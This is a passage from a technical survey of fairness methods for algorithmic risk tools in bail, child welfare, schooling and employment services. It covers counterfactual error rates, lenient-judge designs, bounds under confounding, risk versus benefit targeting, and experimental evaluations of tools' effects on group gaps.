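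One model was trained on all the calls and another only on calls that staff had screened out. The first estimated the risk under the county's past decisions, and the second estimated the risk if nobody investigates. The first model looked better when measured against the recorded outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation reversed the ranking and showed that the first model underestimated the risk for both black and white families.

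The recorded outcomes also made the second model look poorly calibrated across black and white families, because the county had investigated black families more often and investigations reduced the risk of another call. With the doubly robust estimates, the model was well calibrated for both groups.

They also checked how the models ranked children whom the county later removed from home, who were presumably among the most serious cases. If the county screened in the half of calls ranked riskiest, about its usual share, it would include 73% of these children using the second model and just over half using the first. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the second model scored 0.62 at predicting removal and the first 0.48.

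This is good evidence against training on all the calls as if investigations had no effect. It is weaker evidence that the second model measures danger to children. Social workers decide whether to remove a child from home, so the check assumes they judge risk well. A second call to the hotline also depends on who is watching the family and who is willing to report them.

### Changing the labels

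When the counterfactual error rates differ between groups, an institution can adjust the tool's output without rebuilding it. Mishler and colleagues adapt a method that Hardt and colleagues designed for recorded outcomes. The method needs only each person's group and existing label, so it works even if the vendor keeps the tool's formula secret. It flips some labels at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and label. The four probabilities are set to minimize errors while keeping the gaps in both counterfactual error rates below a set limit.

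They illustrate it on ProPublica's COMPAS data, with a limit of 5 percentage points:

| | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of all labels, and the share of wrong labels rose from 36% to 39%. It turned 9% of black defendants' high-risk labels into low-risk ones and 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels into high-risk ones. The false positive gap therefore narrowed mostly because the method wrongly flagged more white defendants. Anyone worried that COMPAS flagged too many harmless people would object to that change.

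The starting rates are close to the recorded ones that ProPublica published, so accounting for detention made little difference here. But the data don't show who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They adjusted only for age, sex, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge. They present the analysis as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS.

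Other limits would remain even with better data. A defendant could reasonably object to a risk label that depends on race and a random draw, and a court might agree. The method can also produce a tool that has equal error rates in every group but is useless. When Mishler and colleagues applied it to the Allegheny County calls and treated a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the best of the adjusted tools flagged every call. When they treated a false alarm as more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed case, it flagged almost none.

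Equal error rates in the labels also do not guarantee equal treatment. Mishler and colleagues show that decisions will have equal error rates too if, among people with the same Y(0), any other information staff use is unrelated to group and label. A judge who also considers a defendant's address or job may not meet that condition.

### Learning from lenient judges

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which lets researchers avoid assuming that the files contain everything a judge knows. Lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants, and researchers can observe outcomes for more of the lenient judges' defendants.

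Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. Suppose these judges released 90 of every 100 defendants. To test a policy that would release only 80, the researchers treat the 10 released defendants with the tool's highest risk scores as detained, then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. This works for policies that release fewer defendants than these judges did, but it gives no outcomes for the 10 defendants whom the judges detained.

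In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. The share of her defendants who miss court or face a new arrest would equal the share for the whole population. No judge in New York City releases everyone, but some release 85% of defendants or more, so the researchers extend the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct from 26%, 28% and 30% of those they release, a straight line gives 32% for a judge who releases everyone.

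To measure discrimination, Arnold and colleagues fit the equation

score = constant + Δ × (1 if black) + b × Y(0) + error,

where Δ is the average difference in scores between black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody knows Y(0) for each detained person, but fitting the equation requires only averages, such as the share of black defendants who would commit misconduct. The researchers estimate each of these averages by extending the pattern across judges in the same way.

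A typical risk score built from 12 facts about defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013 rated black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same Y(0). It was trained only on defendants whom judges had released. Because the score is a weighted sum of facts, this gap, Δ, is the sum of each fact's weight times the racial difference in that fact among people with the same Y(0). For example, prior felony convictions contributed to the gap because black defendants were more likely to have them than white defendants who would behave the same way on release. Racially biased policing could cause such a difference.

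The remedy is to subtract each of these differences from black defendants' records before calculating the score. The new score removed the gap and had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the original's. The gain in accuracy came from estimating outcomes for detained defendants as well as released ones, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then made the score slightly less accurate. Even so, a court could have a score that is both fairer and more accurate than the usual method would give, a result Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch".

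The results depend on how the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges. If the defendants whom judges would release last are much more dangerous than the rest, extending the pattern in a straight line will underestimate the risk. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release people. That would be false if lenient judges also set conditions that help defendants return to court. Arnold and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extending the pattern, and they cite earlier research to support the second assumption. They are less sure that their score is legal, because although it lowers the risk of a disparate-impact claim, it uses race explicitly and might count as disparate treatment.

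### Bounds when the files are incomplete

Banks and child-protection agencies may have no random assignment to exploit. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption that nothing is missing from the files with a limit on how much the missing information could matter. With D = 1 for detention, the risk for defendants with case information X is

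P(Y(0) = 1 given X) = μ(X) + π(X) × δ(X).

Here μ(X) is the risk among released defendants, π(X) is the share whom judges detained, and δ(X) is how much riskier the detained defendants were than released ones with the same file. Researchers can estimate the first two from the data, but not δ(X).

Suppose judges released 75 of 100 defendants with the same file, and 15 of those released (20%) missed court. If judges knew nothing beyond the file, δ is zero and the risk is 20% for everyone. Without any assumption, any number of the 25 detained defendants could have missed court, so the overall risk is between 15% and 40%. If the detained defendants were at least as risky as the released ones but no more than twice as risky, the range narrows to 20–25%.

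Random assignment of judges can also supply limits without extending a line. In the example above, the judges who release 90% of defendants see misconduct from 30% of those released, which is 27% of all the defendants assigned to them. If the other 10% had been released, anywhere from none to all of them could have committed misconduct, so the rate for the whole population lies between 27% and 37%. The straight-line estimate of 32% is more precise only because it relies on stronger assumptions. A third source of limits is a related outcome that is known for everyone, such as default on a credit card as a stand-in for default on a mortgage that the bank refused.

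Error rates and the gaps between groups become ranges in the same way. Rambachan and colleagues applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated the "breakdown" level of hidden confounding at which this gap would disappear. Someone who knows how the bank and its customers make decisions can judge whether that much confounding is plausible, but this judgment can't be tested with the data, and two experts might disagree.

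More recent research covers more questions but has the same limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve from the available data. When a judge may know more than the files record, the paper can give only ranges for these combinations. It has to assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding to get single values.

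After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to recover, and then nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that models built on different assumptions about such patients can perform about equally well on patients whose outcomes are known, yet make drastically different predictions for the rest, so choosing the model with the best measured accuracy would not resolve the disagreement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses specialists' judgements of how these patients might have fared with continued treatment, without trying to settle on a single correct answer for every patient.

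## Should a tool pick out those at highest risk or those who would benefit most?

A school with an accurate estimate of Y(0) can tell which students are likely to fail an exam without a tutor, but not whether a tutor would help them. Suppose the school can tutor only ten students. In one group of ten, each student has an 80% risk of failing, which tutoring would lower only to 75%, perhaps because they have missed too much of the course. In another group of ten, each student has a 50% risk, which tutoring would lower to 20%. Tutoring the first group would prevent 0.5 failures on average (10 × 0.05), while tutoring the second would prevent three (10 × 0.30).

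Raji and colleagues contrast two rules for making this choice. With Y = 1 as the bad outcome, they are

risk rule: help if E[Y(0) given X] > t

benefit rule: help if E[Y(0) − Y(1) given X] > t,

where t is a cut-off that depends on the number of places. The risk rule picks the students at 80%, and the benefit rule picks those at 50%.

Choosing by risk and choosing by benefit pick out the same people if help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the benefit is then a fixed fraction of the baseline risk. Prediction is also enough when the effect of an action is already known. An umbrella will keep you dry, so you only need to know if it will rain to decide whether to carry one. By contrast, nobody knows in advance how well tutoring or job training will work for a particular person.

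### Need or benefit

The risk rule gives priority to the people who are worst off. A student with an 80% risk of failing may have a stronger claim to the school's help than one with a 50% risk, even if tutoring does less for her. But with these numbers, someone who favours the risk rule has to value preventing a failure among the high-risk students at least six times as much as preventing one among the others (3 / 0.5). Under the benefit rule, all failures count equally and the aim is to prevent as many as possible.

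Baseline risk is also easier to estimate than benefit. The school can learn it from students who had no tutor. To estimate the benefit, it needs comparable students with and without tutors, and enough of them to detect how the difference in outcomes varies. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that real datasets can hold too little information for this. Choosing people by risk usually did better than choosing them at random. When the researchers simulated more accurate estimates of benefit, choosing by benefit did better still, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people. The result supports choosing by benefit in principle, but an agency with poor estimates may not see the gain.

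Homelessness services in the United States mostly rank people by need. Many use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores "vulnerability". Raji and colleagues interpret this as the chance that a person will become homeless again within two years without extra housing support. Local agencies adopted the questionnaire widely after the federal government required them to have a formal way to set priorities, although its developers had lacked the resources to validate it for such wide use. The score doesn't estimate how much a rent subsidy or a permanent home would reduce a person's risk, so an agency that uses it has chosen to rank people by risk, perhaps without discussing whether to rank them by benefit instead.

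An agency could also change what it offers if the most vulnerable people would gain little from it. Raji and colleagues suggest more intensive help in such cases. The students at 80% might need a repeated year or a smaller class instead of a tutor.

### Effects on the gap between groups

Either rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, though it may seem that the risk rule narrows it and the benefit rule widens it. In both cases below, each group has 100 people, and only ten people in total can be helped. In the first case, everyone in the first group has a 50% risk, which help lowers to 20%, and everyone in the second has an 80% risk, which help lowers to 75%. In the second case, ten people in the first group have a 90% risk, which help lowers to 60%, and the other 90 have a 10% risk that help doesn't change. Everyone in the second group has a 50% risk, which help lowers to 10%.

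| | Who gets the places | Bad outcomes prevented | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, risk rule | Second group | 0.5 | 30 | 29.5 |
| First case, benefit rule | First group | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Second case, risk rule | First group | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Second case, benefit rule | Second group | 4 | 32 | 28 |

The risk rule widens the gap in the second case because the few people at highest risk belong to the group that is better off on average.

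A rule that selects those who would benefit most can also favour people who are easier to reach. *Mind the Gap: Optimal and Equitable Encouragement Policies* (Zhou, 2023) studies decisions in which an agency can only encourage or recommend something. The benefit of a reminder, like that of a decision tool, depends on whether people act on it and how much acting helps. Zhou analyses a San Francisco trial that texted reminders to people who had to complete an interview to keep their food assistance. Among the people a benefit rule would select, completing the interview helped white and non-white recipients about equally, but the reminders did less to get non-white recipients to the interview. A city that sent reminders only where they worked best would therefore favour white recipients. Zhou suggests redesigning the outreach, for instance by helping people schedule the interview.

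The same method suggests changes to pretrial supervision in Cook County, Illinois. The county places each defendant on a grid according to two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and recommends supervised release for defendants in the highest-risk cells. As far as Zhou knows, nobody had used outcome data to set these cut-offs. Zhou looked for a grid that would minimize a weighted total in which a missed court date counted five times as much as putting someone under supervision. About 18% of defendants could still receive the strictest recommendation.

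The new grid reduced the worst-case gap between groups in supervision from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points, even though the calculation included no penalty for unfairness. The worst case is the largest gap possible under Zhou's limits on how judges might respond to recommendations they had not previously received for such defendants. Separate grids by age lowered the gap slightly more, to 2.2 or 2.3 points. Allowing for some unrecorded information behind judges' decisions gave a similar gap of 2.6 points. These figures come from past records of released defendants, not a field trial, and they assume that judges would respond to the new recommendations much as they did to the old ones.

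### Principal fairness

A fairness standard can also take account of whom a decision helps. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that people whom a decision would affect in the same way should have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. They sort people into principal strata, which are classes defined by both potential outcomes. For a judge who may detain a defendant (D = 1), with a new crime as the outcome, there are four:

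- "Dangerous" defendants would commit a new crime whether detained or released.
- "Preventable" defendants would do so only if released.
- "Backlash" defendants would do so only if detained.
- "Safe" defendants would not do so in either case.

Principal fairness requires P(D = 1 given stratum, A = a) to be the same for every group a. Imai and Jiang give an example with 500 defendants in each group:

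| Defendants | First group detained | Second group detained |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All with a recorded new crime | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All without a recorded new crime | 100 of 250 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
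| All who would commit a crime if released | 190 of 290 (66%) | 160 of 260 (62%) |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness because the detention rates match in every stratum. But they violate equalized odds, because among people with a recorded new crime, the judge detained 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The first group has more defendants in the dangerous stratum, whom the judge detains most often. The decisions also violate the counterfactual version of equalized odds, as the last row shows, because that version combines dangerous and preventable defendants. The counterfactual version would agree with principal fairness if detention always prevented new crimes, since there would then be no dangerous or backlash defendants.

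If each stratum made up the same share of both groups, principal fairness would imply equalized odds. Imai and Jiang expect equal shares to be rare, because racial discrimination affects people's income and other circumstances, which in turn affect how they would behave under each decision. Their standard avoids the dispute over whether race can be a cause, because it compares what would happen to people under different decisions, not what would happen if their race were different.

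Principal fairness doesn't require good decisions, however. A judge who detained everyone would satisfy it. In the table, the judge detains 80% of the dangerous defendants, although detention prevents none of their crimes, and half of the backlash defendants, whose crimes it causes. The strata show what a benefit rule would look for instead, because

E[Y(0) − Y(1) given X] = P(preventable given X) − P(backlash given X).

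Whether decisions meet the standard also depends on the choice of outcome. Decisions that are fair with respect to new crimes may be unfair with respect to missed court dates or lost jobs.

### Why nobody can observe the strata

A released defendant who commits a new crime might be dangerous or preventable, and we can't determine which, even with a perfect experiment. Suppose a school assigns tutors at random, and 50% of students fail without one and 20% fail with one. The average effect is a drop of 30 percentage points in the failure rate. We would see the same data if tutoring saved 30% of students and harmed nobody, or if it saved 50% and caused another 20% to fail by taking time from subjects they were managing well.

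Researchers often rule out the second possibility by assuming *monotonicity*, which here means that help never makes anyone worse off. The share of students whom tutoring would save is then exactly 30%. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, use this assumption to check how many of the people who would benefit actually get help. If b(X) is the expected benefit for someone with case information X, and D = 1 if a rule would help them, then within each group

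share of those who would benefit who get help = average of D × b(X) / average of b(X).

Even with perfect estimates, a benefit rule can reach very different shares of the people who would benefit in different groups. For example, two groups of 200 people might each contain 40 who would benefit. In the first group, the files separate 100 people with a 30% chance of benefiting from 100 with a 10% chance. In the second, the files contain nothing that helps predict who would benefit, so everyone has a 20% chance. If there are 100 places, the benefit rule gives them all to the people with a 30% chance. It reaches 30 of the 40 people in the first group who would benefit, or 75%, and none of the 40 in the second. Collecting better information on the second group might do more to fix this than changing the rule.

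If help might harm some people, Kallus and Zhou replace the single number with a range. Suppose help could harm up to 5% of the people with any given file. The share reached in the first group could then be as low as 30/45 (67%), if none of the people whom help would harm get it, or as high as 35/45 (78%), if all of them do. Possible harm can raise the figure because the average effect is fixed, so for each extra person harmed, help must save one more.

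Kallus and Zhou tried this on data from a French experiment with about 7,950 jobseekers, in which a public job-training programme had an average benefit of only 2.3 percentage points. With so few people benefiting, the ranges were wide. Among jobseekers who would benefit, they found little or no difference by nationality or gender in the share a benefit rule would select. But within this group, the rule was up to 10 percentage points less likely to select older jobseekers than those under 26. Some places would go to young people whom training would not help.

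### Equal treatment and equal results

As in the earlier jobseeker example, equal access to a programme can still leave groups unequal, for instance if some people can't afford transport to a course or have to look after a child. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, therefore look for rules that satisfy two conditions. "Action fairness" requires people with the same case information to have the same chance of help whatever their group, and "outcome fairness" requires them to have the same expected outcome under the rule. (Bian and colleagues also study versions based on counterfactual fairness.)

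They prove that a rule can satisfy both conditions only if neither group does worse both with and without help. If one group does worse in both cases, treating the groups equally always leaves that group with worse outcomes. But suppose that among people with the same file, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second would have the bad outcome without help, and 30% and 20% would have it with help. If an agency helps a randomly chosen half of each group, 35% of each group will have the bad outcome. No other share makes the two rates equal, which illustrates their result that at most one rule can satisfy both conditions.

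In the example, helping everyone would be better for both groups, lowering the rates to 30% and 20%. Even if the agency could afford this, the method in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* would still choose the lottery, because it first finds the fairest rules and then picks the one among them with the best average result. This is the levelling-down objection again, and an agency could avoid it by refusing any rule that leaves both groups worse off than another affordable one.

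When no doubly fair rule exists, the method finds rules for which reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, and picks the most valuable of these. Bian and colleagues tested it on Belgian motor insurance data and on records from an entrepreneurship training programme, where one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of getting an internship. They report that both kinds of fairness improved, with a modest loss of revenue.

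### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

All these methods assume that ranking individuals is worth the effort. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) question this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data from the state's Dropout Early Warning System. Since 2012, the system has predicted whether students in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about each student and their school. Counsellors use its low-, moderate- and high-risk labels to decide which students to look at first.

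The labels sort students well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. But the underlying scores were calibrated differently for white and non-white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would therefore reach white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out. In 2019–20, 94% of white students and 75% of black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, so the ranking could have widened an already large gap, though the study could not establish whether it did.

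Perdomo and colleagues estimated the labels' effect by comparing students just on either side of a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. These students are nearly identical except for their label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off measures the label's effect. Getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped a little or not at all, and the method doesn't measure their effect on students far from the cut-offs.

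Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In one that randomly assigned 73 schools, warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence in their first year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A tool combined with substantial help may do better. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, although such a trial can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the advising.

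Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well using only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average income. Within a school, test scores and other facts about individual students were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions from school or district data were also "much more actionable", since the state can direct money and training to a school.

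This argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, a school gains nothing by finding the students at the highest risk, because helping others prevents just as many dropouts. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could still want individual scores, because without them a struggling student in a successful school might get no help. Perdomo and colleagues also warn that the result depends on Wisconsin's segregation and may not hold in places such as New York City.

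### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spend could improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, began a formal study of this choice, and Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, extended it to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom the agency screens, and define

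prediction-access ratio = gain from screening more people / gain from predicting better.

Suppose an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest. It can screen 20% of jobseekers, and its predictions explain 25% of the variation in outcomes. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, the office finds 43.6% of the people it is looking for. Raising the share of variation explained to 45% would increase this to 54.4%. Screening 40% of jobseekers with the original predictions would increase it to 69.0%. The prediction-access ratio, which divides the gain from more screening by the gain from better prediction, is 25.4 / 10.8, or about 2.4.

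Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the ratio is at least 1 whenever predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency can screen no more people than it is looking for. Many current tools explain about 20%. Better prediction matters most when a tool explains almost none of the variation, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency has just enough capacity for the people it wants to find. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results, and larger expansions had an even greater advantage. Raji and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Fischer-Abaigar and others in support of expanding access.

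The office should expand if the cost of extra capacity, divided by the cost of a matching improvement in prediction, is below the ratio. A ratio above 1 is not enough by itself, because ten more points of capacity may cost far more than ten more points of explained variation. In the example, screening twice as many people is the better choice unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model.

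The calculation also assumes that screening someone by mistake does no harm. This is reasonable for an offer of job counselling, but not for detention or a child-protection investigation, where doubling capacity would wrongly burden many more people. And the calculation counts people as a success once the agency has found them, but if help would lower their risk only from 80% to 75%, finding more of them would prevent few bad outcomes.

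## How can a tool's effect on group gaps be measured?

An employment office can calculate how many more people a better model would identify. But to learn whether using the model narrows the gap between men and women, it has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so researchers estimate it using several designs, presented below starting with those that need the weakest assumptions.

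### Randomizing who sees the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a Public Safety Assessment score before deciding whether to set cash bail. The cases with and without a score were therefore alike on average, even in unrecorded ways, so a difference in decisions or outcomes between them is an effect of showing the score. To measure the effect on a gap between two groups, the evaluator calculates this difference within each group and subtracts one group's result from the other's.

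The design assumes that showing a score in one case doesn't affect other cases, but it assumes nothing about how judges decide. Courts can use it even where the law requires a human to make the decision. The result applies only to that court's rules and its previous practice.

A fall in new arrests would not prove that judges had decided better, since they might simply have set bail for more people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to have a new arrest, and setting bail for someone who would have had none if released. They show how one trial can compare the mistakes of a judge alone, a judge with a tool, and the tool alone. These invented figures, for 1,000 cases in each arm of a trial, show how it works:

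| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool recommends release** | **650** | **650** |
| Released, no new arrest | 510 | 530 |
| Released, new arrest | 90 | 100 |
| Bail set | 50 | 20 |
| **Tool recommends bail** | **350** | **350** |
| Released, no new arrest | 80 | 75 |
| Released, new arrest | 20 | 15 |
| Bail set | 250 | 260 |

With the score, 115 released people have a new arrest instead of 110, which is five more mistakes. Nobody can count the people who faced bail unnecessarily. But because of the randomization, both arms contain the same number of people, on average, who would have no new arrest if released. The judge released 590 of them without the score and 605 with it, so the score spared 15 of them from bail. In symbols,

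change in unnecessary bail = P(D = 0, Y = 0 given Z = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0 given Z = 1).

Both terms on the right are in the records. Overall, the score prevents ten mistakes per 1,000 cases. An evaluator who thinks unnecessary bail is worse than a missed arrest can give unnecessary bail more weight.

The tool alone is harder to evaluate because it never made the decisions. Researchers can still compute its recommendation in every case and compare it with the judge's decision. In the judge-alone arm, the judge released 100 people for whom the tool recommends bail. Following the tool would have avoided 20 mistakes and caused 80, a net increase of 60. The judge also set bail for 50 people whom the tool would release, and nobody knows whether they would have had a new arrest if released. If all 50 would have, the tool would make 50 more mistakes than the judge in these cases, and if none would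 have, it would make 50 fewer. Overall, the tool would make between 10 and 110 more mistakes than the judge alone.

The other arm narrows this range. There, the judge released 630 of the 650 people whom the tool would release, and 100 of those 630 had a new arrest. The outcomes of the other 20 are missing, so between 100 and 120 of the 650 would have a new arrest if released. In the judge-alone arm, 90 such people had a new arrest, so between 10 and 30 of the 50 people with bail would have had one if released. The tool alone would therefore make between 30 and 70 more mistakes than the judge. More cases would not shrink this range to a single number, because some outcomes would still be missing. The range is narrowest when judges and the tool mostly agree about whom to release.

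The same calculation works for a tool that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested recommendations from Llama 3, an open language model. In interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases, they found that showing the judge the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if hearing the score from the judge changed how the defendant behaved. It also counts bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again if released, even if bail would not prevent the arrest.

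### Randomizing which score people see

An institution that wants every case to have a score can instead randomize between two scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university. They trained two models to predict admission from the same kinds of information, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from.

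Deliberately showing officers a misleadingly low score would have been unethical. Here, no applicant received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse, yet chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower of an applicant's two scores. For the 14,305 applicants with different scores, this allows an estimate of

E[D(higher score shown) − D(lower score shown)],

where D = 1 means admission. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

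| Applicants | Number | Effect on admission (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with different scores | 14,305 | 0.42 | −0.2 to 1.1 |
| Underrepresented minorities | 1,740 | 1.56 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Others | 12,565 | 0.25 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| First in family at college | 2,342 | 0.52 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Others | 11,963 | 0.40 | −0.3 to 1.1 |
| Women | 4,210 | 0.02 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| Men | 10,095 | 0.57 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

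Most of these estimates are close to zero, and none is statistically significant. The two-year model rated applicants from underrepresented minorities about half a point higher than the one-year model did, but the researchers found no sign that this affected admissions. Still, only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of 1.1 percentage points would change their chance of admission by about a quarter.

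The experiment measures the effect of seeing one score instead of another, not the effect of having scores at all. Officers may have paid little attention to either score, or they may have relied on the scores but treated small differences as noise. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and officers might respond more to a tool that recommends a decision.

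### Cut-offs and comparisons over time

If an agency has adopted a tool and will not randomize, the tool's cut-offs may still allow a good comparison. Regression discontinuity, the method behind the Wisconsin dropout study, assumes that people just above and just below a cut-off would have had nearly the same outcomes if they had received the same label. This assumption fails if caseworkers can change an answer on a form to move a client across the cut-off, or if another rule, such as eligibility for a benefit, starts at the same score.

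To study a gap, the evaluator estimates the jump at the cut-off for each group and compares the two jumps. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so it may reveal little about the overall gap if few members of one group have scores there. The method also compares two labels within a system that already uses the tool, so it misses any changes that adopting the tool made for everyone. The Wisconsin estimates were imprecise even with all students together, and separate estimates by race would be even less precise.

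Difference-in-differences compares places that adopt a tool with places that don't, before and after adoption. In this invented example, one of two counties adopts a pretrial tool:

| Detention rate | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting county, group a | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| Adopting county, group b | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| Other county, group a | 30% | 27% | −3 |
| Other county, group b | 40% | 38% | −2 |

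Subtracting the changes in the other county leaves an effect of −3 points for group a and −2 for group b. The tool lowered detention in both groups but widened the gap between them by 1 point. This estimate of the change in the gap is right only if, without the tool, the gap in the adopting county would have changed by the same amount as in the other county. This assumption is weaker than the one needed to estimate each group's effect separately, because anything that changes both groups' rates by the same amount cancels out.

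The estimate will be wrong if another reform with unequal effects takes effect at the same time as the tool. Liu and colleagues write that it is hard to separate the effect of pretrial tools on jail populations from the effect of a wider reform movement among prosecutors. Evaluators can check whether the gaps moved together before adoption, but this does not guarantee that they would have kept moving together without the tool.

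Researchers using difference-in-differences can choose among many comparison counties and periods, and journals tend to prefer significant results. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, cites evidence that published difference-in-differences studies show more signs of selective reporting than randomized trials or regression discontinuity studies do.

### Forecasting before anyone uses the tool

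An agency would usually like to know a tool's effect before adopting it. Zezulka and Genin show when old records are enough for a forecast. If D is the programme a jobseeker receives and Y = 1 means long-term unemployment, the forecast for group a is

P_after(Y = 1 given a) = sum over x and d of P_before(Y = 1 given a, x, d) × P_before(x given a) × P_after(d given a, x).

The records show how people with case information x fared in each programme d and how common such people are. The last factor comes from the proposed policy, which determines who would get which programme. The forecast depends on five assumptions, the first three of which the earlier example of court supervision also needed:

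| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| Consistency | One programme name covers courses of very different quality |
| No unmeasured confounding | Caseworkers choose partly by their impression of a client's motivation |
| Overlap, for every programme the policy would give people | No women had ever entered a programme that the policy would offer them |
| Each programme keeps working equally well for similar people | A course helps some jobseekers only by moving them ahead of others, so it stops helping when everyone takes it |
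| The mix of people who become unemployed stays the same | People find jobs through a programme, lose them, and return with different work histories |

Zezulka and Genin compare two ways of using a risk score. The employment service in Flanders, Belgium, contacts the people at highest risk first. Austria's proposed policy would concentrate help on people in the middle. Its rationale was that help would do little for people with very good or very bad prospects. The Austrian model also included an "obligation to care" that counted only against women, so withholding help from the highest-risk people could penalize women for looking after relatives.

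Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, use an invented population to show how much this choice could matter. Half the jobseekers are women. Caring duties raise a person's risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points, and 60% of women and 20% of the others have such duties. A programme with places for 40% of jobseekers lowers every participant's risk by 20 points. When the office assigns places at random, 56% of women and 44% of the others become long-term unemployed.

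Without the programme, the rates would be 64% and 52%, a gap of 12 points. The Belgian-style policy gives every place to people with caring duties, which lowers the rates by 12 points (60% of 20) and 4 points (20% of 20), to 52% and 48%. The gap therefore falls to 4 points, whereas it rises to 17 under the Austrian-style policy. Both policies use the same scores, so group metrics computed from the scores could not be used to detect this difference.

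Their later paper used records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated the effects of six programmes with a doubly robust method, then simulated each policy for 32,148 people. Vocational training and computer courses reduced long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. In the forecasts below, people are assigned in order of priority, and each gets the most effective programme that still has room.

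| | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Belgian-style, existing places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
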